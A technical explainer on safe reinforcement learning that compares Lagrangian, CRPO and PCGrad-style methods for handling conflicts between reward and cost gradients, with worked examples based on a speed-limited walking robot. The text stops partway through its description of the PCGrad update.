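# Resolving Conflicts Between Reward and Safety-Cost Gradients by Projection and Blending

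## Reward, cost and switching between their gradients

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes one number, the reward. The safe version adds a second number, the cost, which measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, falls or speeding. The two often conflict, because the change to the controller that raises reward fastest tends to raise cost as well. At each training step, one family of methods compares the direction that raises reward fastest with the direction that lowers cost fastest. Where they oppose each other, these methods project one against the other or blend them with weights. They are meant to improve on a simpler algorithm that follows one direction at a time.

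### A robot with a speed limit

A common test task is a simulated walking robot that must not go too fast. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page documents a widely used version, in which each time step above a threshold speed has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The developers set the threshold at half the top speed an agent reaches when it trains without a limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of forward speed and a bonus for staying upright, minus a penalty for joint torque. In *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for the two-legged Walker2d robot at 2.34 metres per second on the easiest level. Episodes last 2,000 steps and the allowed cost is 25, so the robot may exceed the threshold in 1.25% of steps.

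The cost limit on this task is restrictive. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a humanoid on it without regard to cost, the humanoid earned a reward of 5,376 at a cost of 1,153, about 46 times the limit. A standard safe method reduced the cost to 12, but the reward fell to 2,443.

The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states $s$ (the robot's joint positions and velocities), actions $a$ (torques), the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$, a cost limit $d$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Write $J_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$ for the expected total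 reward and $J_c(\theta)$ for the same sum over costs. The task is then

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le d.$$

The difference $J_c-d$ is the constraint residual, which is positive when the policy breaks the limit. Since the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still have some episodes with very high cost. Implementers can easily miss that the theory discounts the cost, while Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, compare the undiscounted sum over an episode with a limit of 25.

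The best policy normally has a safety cost right at the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, provided that every policy that maximises reward alone exceeds the limit. If a policy's cost were below the limit, mixing in a little reward-maximising behaviour would increase its reward and keep it within the limit, so it could not have been the best. Training therefore tends to spend much of its time near the limit, where choosing between the reward and cost gradients is hardest.

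### Two gradients and the angle between them

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, record what happened, and estimate which small change to $\theta$ would have the best effect. There are two such estimates in a CMDP, one for each objective:

$$g_r=\nabla_\theta J_r=\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

$$g_c=-\nabla_\theta J_c=-\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

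The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with the policy's average there, and $A_c$ is the equivalent for cost. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the parameter change that makes the action more likely. So a step along the reward direction $g_r$ makes rewarding actions more likely, and a step along the cost-reducing direction $g_c$ makes costly actions less likely. Both directions are estimated from the same batch of recorded experience.

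A small step of size $\alpha$ along any direction $v$ changes reward by about $\alpha\,g_r\cdot v$ and cost by about $-\alpha\,g_c\cdot v$, with errors that shrink faster than $\alpha$. The gradients conflict when $g_r\cdot g_c<0$, which means that the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees and a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. Signs vary from paper to paper. Fan and colleagues write $g_c$ for the gradient of cost itself, rather than its negative, as here, so their condition for a conflict is a positive inner product.

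A longer stride earns the robot more reward by increasing its speed, but near 2.34 metres per second it also leads to more time steps above the speed threshold. Better balance and gentler torques increase reward without adding speed. Only part of the reward gradient therefore conflicts with reducing cost, and the methods all try to address that conflict while keeping the rest of the gradient.

Two parameters are enough to show this with numbers. Let

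$$g_r=(2,0),\qquad g_c=(-1,1).$$

The first parameter can represent stride length, which raises both reward and cost. The second can represent how evenly the robot holds its speed, which reduces the number of steps over the threshold without affecting reward. The inner product is $-2$ and the lengths are $2$ and $\sqrt2$, so the cosine of the angle is $-1/\sqrt2$ and the angle is 135 degrees. This is a clear conflict, though well short of the 180 degrees at which the two vectors would point in opposite directions.

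Gradients only describe the immediate neighbourhood of the current policy, and the same distance in parameters can change behaviour hardly at all or drastically. Many algorithms therefore impose a trust region, a bound on how far one update may move the policy. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}\right],$$

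which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) enforces such a bound directly, and the more common PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar effect by clipping its objective. The worked numbers below use a plain step size of 0.1 instead.

### One multiplier for two objectives

The most common way to handle both objectives at once is to add them up. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight of cost in the combined objective $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, whose gradient is $g_r+\lambda g_c$. In the running example $\lambda=0.5$ gives the direction $(1.5,0.5)$, which raises cost, $\lambda=1$ gives $(1,1)$, which leaves cost flat, and $\lambda=2$ gives $(0,2)$, which lowers cost and earns no reward at all. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the usual practice is to learn it, with the update

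$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(J_c-d)\right).$$

The example code in the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms, starts $\lambda$ at 0.001, with a learning rate $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. Under the plain rule above, one update with a measured cost of 50 would raise $\lambda$ to 0.876.

Part of the trouble is timing. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. It grows for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit, and it then drives cost far below the limit before shrinking again. Cost and multiplier therefore oscillate slowly, a quarter-cycle out of phase. The paper's remedy is to add terms for the current size of the violation and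 its trend, as an industrial PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller does.

The other problem is that settings do not carry over from task to task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks and found that the best value depends heavily on the task. They also compared the plain update with the PID version, and neither was consistently better. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain update finished at a cost of 7.8 and PID at 15.6. When the limit was 25, only PID met it, finishing at 24.9 against 26.7 for the plain update. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest fixed multiplier that kept at least three quarters of the unpenalised return was 1 in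 one environment and 30 in two others.

This complaint can be overstated. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of two Lagrangian methods, final cost stayed close to the limit in most configurations. A tenfold change in the multiplier's learning rate made almost no difference on their simplest navigation task, but on a robot-arm task it reduced reward from 57 to 41 and pushed cost over the limit. Those runs lasted 500 million steps, which may have given the multiplier time to settle. Final cost also doesn't show violations during training. On the humanoid speed task, both methods broke the limit during training and met it at the end.

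The difficulty would remain even if the multiplier had no lag. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for a fixed policy and a $\lambda$ bounded between zero and some maximum, the exact multiplier acts as a switch, with a value of zero whenever cost is under the limit and the maximum whenever cost is over it.

### Switching with CRPO

If the ideal multiplier acts as a switch, an algorithm can drop the multiplier and switch between the gradients directly. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does this with constraint-rectified policy optimization, which follows $g_r$ while the policy meets the limit and $g_c$ while it does not.

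1. Run the current policy and estimate how much reward and how much cost follow from each state and action.
2. Average the cost estimates over a sample of states and actions to get an estimate $\bar J_c$ of the policy's expected cost. This needs no further interaction with the environment.
3. If $\bar J_c>d+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, take one step that lowers cost and ignore reward.
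4. Otherwise take one step that raises reward and ignore cost.

Each step can use TRPO, PPO or any other policy optimiser, and there is no multiplier to initialise or tune. The choice of gradient depends only on the current cost estimate, so the algorithm returns to the reward gradient as soon as that estimate is back within bounds, whereas a learned multiplier may take many updates to shrink to zero. The starting policy need not be safe.

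The tolerance $\eta$ and the choice of which policy to return both matter when reimplementing CRPO. Xu and colleagues used $\eta=0.5$ in their experiments and report that results hardly depended on it, while Tomilin and colleagues used a tolerance of zero. A larger $\eta$ moves the switching point from $d$ up to $d+\eta$, but there is still only one switching point, so the algorithm can still flip back and forth across it. The original algorithm returns a random pick from the policies at which it took a reward step, all of which had an estimated cost within tolerance. Tomilin and colleagues instead evaluate the final policy, whose cost can be above or below the limit.

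### The complaint about oscillation

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that near the limit CRPO goes back and forth between its two objectives, and that when the gradients conflict this wastes samples and can make exploration unsafe. The running example shows what they have in mind. Take a limit of 25, a tolerance of zero and a policy whose cost is 24.9. CRPO takes a reward step, finds itself over the limit, and takes a cost step:

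| | Parameter change | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step, $0.1\,g_r$ | (0.2, 0) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Cost step, $0.1\,g_c$ | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both together | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.2 | 0 |

Cost has gone from 24.9 to 25.1 and back to 24.9, and the cycle starts again. The second step lost half the reward gained in the first, and its only benefit for safety was to undo the first step's increase in cost. A single step of 0.1 along $(1,1)$ would have reached the same point with one batch of experience instead of two, without exceeding the limit in between. If $g_c$ were half as long, CRPO would need two cost steps to undo each reward step, and so three batches to reach the same point.

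The complaint about oscillation is fair, though narrower than the word suggests. The pair of steps still increases reward at the same cost, but CRPO wastes data and briefly exceeds the limit. Neither happens when the policy is well inside the limit. At a cost of 10, the full reward step is better even if the gradients conflict, because the cost can rise without exceeding the limit. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, no other way of combining them would help, because no small step could improve both.

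It is harder to say how much this matters in real training. When Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems, its cost tracked the limit almost exactly, but their curves were averaged over ten runs, which would smooth out any flipping from one update to the next. On the much harder humanoid speed task, Tomilin and colleagues measured final costs of 29 to 36 for CRPO, above the limit of 25. That is consistent with the critics' worry, but final costs don't measure how many updates cancelled each other out.

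Gu and colleagues took their remedy from multi-task learning, where several tasks share one network and their gradients conflict. They borrowed the idea of PCGrad, a 2020 method that removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's. They also added a slack zone around the cost limit, in which the reward and cost gradients both contribute to the update.

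## Measuring the conflict between the two gradients

PCGrad and its descendants change an update only when the two gradients oppose each other, so they can help only on those updates. An implementer can check how often this happens on a live training run before writing any projection code, because safe-learning algorithms already estimate both gradients and the angle between them takes a few lines of code to compute. The angle is harder to interpret, because sampling noise can hide a real conflict or create a false one, and because the gradients should point in opposite directions at the end of successful training.

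### What to log at each update

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, set out the usual procedure. Their safety signal is a learned estimate of long-run risk, but the calculation is the same for an ordinary cost:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ steps and estimate the advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ at every step.
2. Average $A_r\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and $-A_c\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over that batch to get the estimates $\hat g_r$ and $\hat g_c$.
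3. Flatten each estimate into a vector with one entry per policy parameter and compute

$$\cos(\hat g_r,\hat g_c)=\frac{\hat g_r\cdot\hat g_c}{\lVert\hat g_r\rVert\,\lVert\hat g_c\rVert}.$$

Measuring the conflict requires separate gradients for reward and safety cost, which adds a second backward pass to an algorithm that normally differentiates one combined objective. The best time to measure it is at the start of the update, while the policy still matches the one that gathered the data. PPO then takes many more steps on the same batch, and its clipping removes some samples from the gradient during those steps. Both gradients should cover only the policy's parameters, not those of the value networks, and the reward gradient should exclude any bonus for random behaviour.

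The cosine alone is not enough. Four quantities are worth logging, shown here for the running example of the walking robot at a cost of 24.9:

| Quantity | Running example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.71 | How strongly the gradients oppose each other |
| Share of updates with a negative cosine | Needs many updates | How often a projection would act |
| Norm ratio, $\lVert g_r\rVert/\lVert g_c\rVert$ | 1.41 | Which gradient dominates a plain sum |
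| Constraint residual | −0.1 | Whether the conflict matters yet |

The norm ratio matters because, together with the cosine, it determines whether a conflict harms an objective. The plain sum $g_r+g_c$ makes one objective worse exactly when the cosine is below $-\min(\|g_r\|,\|g_c\|)/\max(\|g_r\|,\|g_c\|)$. If the norms are equal, the sum never harms either objective. If one norm is ten times the other, an angle of 96 degrees is enough to cause harm. Many implementations first divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the norm ratio but not the cosine, so the ratio should be logged with that scaling undone.

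The residual needs consistent units. Algorithms that learn from stored experience usually compare the limit with a discounted prediction of cost, while the user states the limit as a total per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* converts one to the other with

$$d=d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

where $T$ is the episode length. For its navigation tasks, with 400 steps, a discount factor of 0.975 and an episode limit of 10, the converted limit is 1.0. Subtracting 10 from the discounted prediction would make nearly every policy look safe.

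### The choice of inner product

The cosine above treats every parameter alike, which is right only if the optimiser does too. Suppose an optimiser turns a gradient $g$ into the step $Pg$, for some matrix $P$. A small step to reduce cost is then proportional to $Pg_c$, and it changes reward in proportion to

$$g_r^\top P\,g_c.$$

The sign of this product determines whether reducing cost harms reward. Plain gradient steps correspond to $P=I$, the ordinary inner product in parameter space. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, rescales each parameter separately, so it corresponds roughly to a diagonal $P$.

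Trust-region methods such as TRPO use the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)^\top\right].$$

For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The best step of a given KL size follows $F^{-1}g$, so $P=F^{-1}$. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove that their trust-region method raises reward, for a small enough step, if the pure cost-reducing step $\Delta_c$ satisfies $g_r\cdot\Delta_c\ge0$. Since $\Delta_c$ is a positive multiple of $F^{-1}g_c$, this condition rules out conflict between the gradients in the Fisher metric but not in the Euclidean one.

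The two can disagree completely. Take the running example, $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$, and suppose that

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this matrix, lengthening the stride alone changes the robot's behaviour much more than lengthening it and steadying the speed together. The Fisher product is $g_r^\top F^{-1}g_c=2$, and the cosine is $+0.71$ instead of the ordinary $-0.71$, so the angle is 45 degrees rather than 135. The trust-region step for reward is proportional to $F^{-1}g_r=(2,4)$, which raises reward and also lowers cost, so a projection triggered by the ordinary cosine would correct a conflict that this step doesn't have.

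Computing the Fisher product takes one extra inner product if the algorithm already solves for the cost step. Implementations usually add a damping constant to the diagonal of $F$ to keep that calculation stable, which moves the result closer to the one the ordinary metric gives. Wagner and colleagues used 0.02 for their own method and 0.1 for the other trust-region methods they tested. In the example, a damping constant of 1 would make the product zero.

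A different option is to compare gradients in the space of actions. COX-Q, the algorithm in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trains networks called critics to predict the total reward and total cost that will follow an action. At each state it differentiates those predictions with respect to the action itself, and it weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the policy's Gaussian noise:

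$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle_\Sigma=g_i^\top\Sigma\,g_j.$$

The vectors have only two entries for the navigation robots and 17 for the humanoid. The weighting follows the rule above, because COX-Q explores by shifting the mean action along $\Sigma g$. This weighting can also change whether the gradients count as conflicting. If the reward and cost-reducing directions for two torques are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$, their unweighted dot product is $-0.5$. But if the policy has nearly settled on the first torque, with a variance of 0.1 against 1 for the second, the weighted product is $+0.4$.

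Comparing actions state by state also misses a kind of conflict that parameters create. On open floor, going faster earns reward and has no effect on cost. Next to a hazard, slowing down reduces cost and may hardly affect reward. Neither state contains a conflict between actions. But one network controls speed in both, and a parameter that raises speed everywhere receives opposite instructions from the two objectives. For a policy trained by differentiating the critics through its mean action, leaving aside the policy's noise, the parameter-space product is

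$$g_r\cdot g_c=\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[a_r(s)^\top J(s)\,J(s')^\top a_c(s')\right],$$

where $a_r$ and $a_c$ are the action-space directions and $J(s)$ is the derivative of the mean action with respect to the parameters. The average runs over all pairs of states $s$ and $s'$, while a state-by-state test looks only at pairs in which the two are the same. A low rate of conflict in action space is therefore weak evidence about the parameter updates that PCGrad-style methods modify.

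### What sampling noise does to the cosine

Each estimated gradient is the true gradient plus an error, $\hat g=g+\varepsilon$. Suppose that the errors in the two gradients are independent and that each is $k$ times as long as its true gradient. On average the errors add nothing to the inner product, since they point in unrelated directions. They do add to the lengths, because $\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\approx(1+k^2)\lVert g\rVert^2$. So

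$$\cos(\hat g_r,\hat g_c)\approx\frac{\cos(g_r,g_c)}{1+k^2}.$$

When the noise is three times as large as the signal, a true cosine of $-0.5$ appears as about $-0.05$. Someone reading the log would see an angle of about 93 degrees instead of the true 120 and conclude that the objectives hardly interact.

Individual readings scatter around that average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ if the noise spreads evenly over $n$ directions. The small policy networks that Wagner and colleagues trained have up to about 10,000 parameters. If the noise filled all of those dimensions, the standard deviation would be only 0.01, and nearly every reading would be negative. But gradient noise usually concentrates in far fewer directions. With 100 effective directions, the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 31% of readings would be positive even though the true cosine stayed at $-0.5$.

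The share of negative cosines between the two gradients is a poor measure of conflict on its own, because unrelated gradients also give a share near one half. *CORD* (2026) compares a reinforcement-learning gradient with one for imitating a teacher model in a language-model agent, and reports a negative cosine in 48.2% of 2,741 mini-batch records. That share could come from real conflicts that come and go or from unrelated gradients.

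In practice the errors are not independent, because both gradients come from the same batch. If the batch happens to contain several unusually long strides, they affect the estimates of reward and cost together. For $N$ independent samples the expected product is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_r\cdot\hat g_c]=\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)g_r\cdot g_c-\tfrac1N\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_rA_c\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2\right].$$

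The second term is negative when the actions that earn extra reward also tend to incur extra cost, as with the walking robot, and it exaggerates the conflict. When rewarding actions tend to be the safer ones, it conceals one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, the measured cosine is about $(\cos+k^2\rho)/(1+k^2)$, and with $k=3$ the errors can outweigh the signal:

| True cosine | Correlation of errors | Measured cosine |
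|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.40 |

The second row is right only by accident, since the shared error happens to cancel the shrinkage.

The remedy is to estimate $g_r$ from one half of the batch and $g_c$ from the other, which makes their errors independent and the inner product unbiased. Each episode should stay whole within one half, since steps within an episode are correlated. Swapping the halves and averaging the two products uses all the data. The inner product of the two halves' estimates of the same gradient also gives an unbiased estimate of its squared length. The ratio of these estimates from a single update is still unreliable, and the squared-length estimate can be negative, so it is better to average the products over many updates before dividing. If the noise is three times the signal, there are 100 effective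 directions, and the true cosine is $-0.5$, averaging over about 100 updates reduces the error to roughly a quarter of the inner product's true size. This works only if the true gradients change little over those updates. Splitting also cannot remove errors in the critics, which both halves share.

The ordinary same-batch cosine still answers one practical question. A projection method acts on the noisy estimates it has, so their cosine determines whether it will change the current update. Logging both versions separates how often the method acts from how often it has a reason to. (Noise also biases the blended updates that follow.)

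Costs make the problem worse because they are often rare. On the Swimmer speed-limit task, Wagner and colleagues' policies ended with an average cost of 0.87 per episode. Their batches held 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a typical batch contained about 17 costly steps out of 20,000, probably bunched in a few episodes. They report that some updates on this task failed to reduce cost because of estimation noise. If a batch contains no costly steps, a gradient estimated directly from recorded costs is exactly zero and the cosine is undefined. The log should leave a gap there, because recording the cosine as zero would make the objectives look unrelated.

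The usual proofs include none of this. Hao and colleagues show that their projected update improves both objectives when it uses exact gradients. To connect this result to practice, they assume that the errors in the sampled directions vanish. They note that earlier analyses, including PCGrad's, also assume exact gradients.

### Opposed gradients at the best policy

A conflict between the two gradients is not necessarily a problem, even when it is measured perfectly. The previous section showed that the best policy normally has a cost right at the limit, and at that policy the two gradients should point in exactly opposite directions.

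To see why, suppose that a policy sits at the limit and its gradients are not exactly opposed. Remove from $g_r$ its component along $g_c$. What remains is a direction that raises reward and leaves cost unchanged to first order, so a slightly better policy exists, and this one wasn't the best. In the running example that direction is $(1,1)$. The robot can still gain reward by lengthening its stride while steadying its speed. Once it has used up every such opportunity, the gradients satisfy

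$$g_r+\lambda g_c=0,\qquad\lambda=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert}>0,$$

and the cosine is $-1$. (This assumes that both gradients are nonzero.) The $\lambda$ here is the ideal Lagrange multiplier, so the logged norm ratio acquires a meaning at this point. If training ended with $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,0)$, the ratio would be 2, and raising the limit from 25 to 26 would be worth about 2 units of reward. The choice of inner product makes no difference here, because $g_r^\top Pg_c=-\lambda\,g_c^\top Pg_c$ is negative for every positive definite $P$ and the corresponding cosine is again $-1$.

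A cosine that drifts towards $-1$ while the residual settles near zero is therefore a sign of convergence, and projection cannot help there. If the cosine is near $-1$ but cost is far below the limit, the policy can follow the reward gradient and accept the extra cost. If cost is well above the limit, training has reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective to first order, and the only way back to the limit is to give up reward. Distinguishing these cases requires logging the residual along with the cosine.

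Hao and colleagues build the same idea into their convergence result. Their measure of how much is left to gain, in this notation, is

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\lVert g_r+\mu g_c\rVert.$$

When the gradients conflict at an angle $\psi$, this equals $\lVert g_r\rVert\sin\psi$, the length of the part of the reward gradient that does not oppose cost reduction. In the running example it is 1.41, out of a full length of 2. It falls to zero both when the gradients become exactly opposed and when the reward gradient vanishes, which makes it a better convergence measure than the cosine. Noise inflates it, so its trend is more useful than its value. Noise also shrinks the raw cosine toward zero. With independent noise three times the signal, a true cosine of $-1$ is measured as about $-0.1$, so a converged run looks like one whose gradients are almost unrelated.

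### Conflict rates in three experiments

Published measurements are scarce and compare different things. COX-Q's developers counted conflicts between actions. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between two parameter gradients, but its task has no cost limit. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each gradient and the update the algorithm made.

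| Experiment | Vectors compared | Cost limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q on safe navigation | Each action gradient with a weighted sum of both | 10 per episode | Conflict in under 10% of the first 200,000 steps |
| Balancing robot | Balance gradient with navigation gradient | None | Negative cosine in 30.4% of updates |
| SB-TRPO on Car Circle | Each parameter gradient with the actual update | 0 | Updates mostly 60–70 degrees from the reward gradient |

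None of these is the cosine between the reward and cost gradients for a policy near a positive cost limit, where critics of CRPO expect problems.

COX-Q tests for conflict only during data collection, at states where the critics predict a cost above the limit. It forms the combined direction $g_r+\lambda g_c$, where $\lambda$ is the current multiplier, and records a conflict if a step in this direction would lower reward or raise cost. (The paper gives $g_c$ the opposite sign.) This test is narrower than checking for a negative inner product between the two gradients. In the running example, the gradients are 135 degrees apart under the ordinary inner product, but for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 the combined direction harms neither objective, so COX-Q records no conflict.

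When COX-Q finds a conflict, it moves the combined direction to the nearest one that harms neither objective. With $\lambda=3$, for example, the combined direction is $(-1,3)$, which would lower reward, so the correction changes it to $(0,3)$. The algorithm then caps the step so that predicted cost does not exceed the limit, and reduces the maximum step when recent costs have been too high.

This correction rarely applied on five navigation tasks, because the gradients conflicted in under 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in under 2% on PointPush1, where the robot pushes an object to a goal. The paper suggests that conflicts were rare because reward and cost were on similar scales, both between 0 and 30, whereas conflicts in multi-task learning often arise between losses of very different sizes. It also notes that both signals were sparse, so most gradients were close to zero and highly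 random.

The explanation from scale fits COX-Q's definition of conflict better than the usual one, which depends on the sign of the gradients' inner product. Rescaling a gradient can change which of the two dominates their sum, but it cannot change that sign. Sparse signals are also a plausible explanation. Some conflicts may also have gone undetected, because COX-Q doesn't test for conflict where predicted cost is below the limit and the critics underestimated cost early in training.

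The ablation results are consistent with the low rate of conflict. On navigation, COX-Q performed about as well as a version with the same critics and no special exploration, and the paper identifies the underestimated costs as the main bottleneck. On the speed-limit tasks, however, the exploration rule kept the cost of data collection within budget, while a rule without the correction did not. The paper calls conflict significant on those tasks but gives no rate for them, and it states the episode limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. The improvement in reward came mainly from the critics. On the humanoid, none of the competing methods learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so there was no cost for the reward to conflict with.

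The strongest evidence for the correction comes from simulated driving, where the limit was set at 0.01 to make conflicts more frequent, which kept the policy over the limit throughout training. Compared with ORAC, an earlier exploration method given the same type of critics, COX-Q cut collisions and off-road events during training from 3,589 to 1,123 at an intersection and from 3,837 to 1,794 at a T-junction. In 2,000 test drives that required overtaking, ORAC ran out of time in 887 and COX-Q in none. But COX-Q also adjusted its step lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict correction. Each method also had only one training run. CAL, a simpler baseline without this kind of exploration, had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but more collisions in testing.

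Huang and colleagues come closer to a PCGrad-style measurement. Their robot balances on two wheels while driving to a goal around obstacles, using the same wheel torques for both tasks. They recorded the cosine between the balance and navigation gradients at each valid PPO update throughout training. The cosine averaged 0.211, so the gradients were slightly aligned on average, but it was negative in 30.4% of updates, meaning that the gradients conflicted.

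However, both objectives are rewards. The navigation reward already includes the penalties for collisions and for coming close to obstacles, and the algorithm has no threshold at which to stop improving balance. The result shows that a safety-like goal and a task goal can conflict on a real control problem, but it doesn't show what happens near a safety limit. Noise could also account for much of the 30.4%. If the true cosine were constant and the readings were normally distributed around 0.211, a standard deviation of 0.41 would produce the same share. That would be a lot of scatter for a large network unless the noise lay in only a few directions, so some of the variation is probably real.

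They also sorted the updates into thirds by how far the robot was leaning:

| Lean | Mean cosine | Negative cosine | Balance norm ÷ navigation norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.191 | 32.4% | 36.4 |
| Medium | 0.235 | 27.9% | 1.2 |
| High | 0.208 | 30.8% | 1.3 |

The frequency of conflict barely changed, but the relative size of the gradients changed by a factor of about 30. At a ratio of 36.4, a plain sum harms navigation once the angle between the gradients exceeds 91.6 degrees, while at 1.2 the angle must exceed 146 degrees. An implementer who logged only cosines would miss this larger effect. The thirds divide whole updates rather than individual states, so they may partly reflect the stage of training, since a robot leans less once it has learned to balance.

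Their remedy changed the weights but not the directions, giving balance more weight as the robot leans further. The trained policy reached the goal in 98% of trials on a fixed map and 95% on the hardest one. They did not test a projection method, so it is unknown whether correcting the negative cosines would have improved these results.

Wagner and colleagues studied why some safe methods barely learn the task. On Car Circle, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast around a circle without leaving a marked area. They set the cost limit to zero and measured the angles between each update and the reward and cost gradients. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) searches for the most rewarding update that respects the limit and, when it can't find one, takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Its updates, and those of a related method, C-TRPO, were mostly at least 90 degrees from the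 reward gradient. The paper attributes this to long periods of recovery. If so, the angles are also indirect evidence about conflict, because they show how a step that only reduces cost affects reward. Near 90 degrees, the step barely changes reward, so reward stalls but earlier gains aren't undone as the complaint against CRPO describes.

SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient and less than 75 degrees from the cost-reducing direction, so to first order they improved both. The algorithm mixes a pure reward step and a pure cost step of the same KL size, using as much of the reward step as it can while keeping at least 75% of the available cost reduction. If $c$, the cosine between the reward gradient and the cost-reducing direction in the Fisher metric, is below 0.75, the mixed step's predicted reward gain is $c+0.25$ times that of the pure reward step. The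 mixed step therefore raises reward only if $c>-0.25$, so an update less than 90 degrees from the reward gradient means that the two estimated directions were at most mildly opposed.

That bound applies to noisy estimates, and noise pulls cosines towards zero. Truly opposite gradients would pass the test if their measured cosine were $-0.1$. An update also tends to look aligned with the gradient estimates that produced it, including their errors, so a fair check would compare it with gradients from a fresh batch. The paper presents the angles as confirming its guarantee of reward improvement, but that guarantee requires $c\ge0$, and the angles establish only the weaker condition.

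The zero limit also matters because it left CPO little room to increase reward. On Car Circle, CPO's average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero, was 0.96 under a limit of 0 and 8.3 under a limit of 15, while the share of episodes with no violation fell from 99% to 54%. The angles that Wagner and colleagues recorded for CPO under the zero limit could be quite different under the limit of 25 that is common on these benchmarks.

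## Removing the opposing components by projection

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". With exact gradients and a small enough step, PCGrad improves both objectives whenever some direction would improve both. But its calculation doesn't involve the cost limit, so the update is the same whether or not cost needs reducing.

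### The PCGrad update

For one reward and one cost, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute $g_r$ and $g_c$ from the current batch and keep a copy of both.
2. If $g_r\cdot g_c\ge0$, leave both unchanged.
3. Otherwise, remove from each gradient its component along the other:

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

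4. Add the two vectors and give the result to the optimiser in place of the ordinary gradient.

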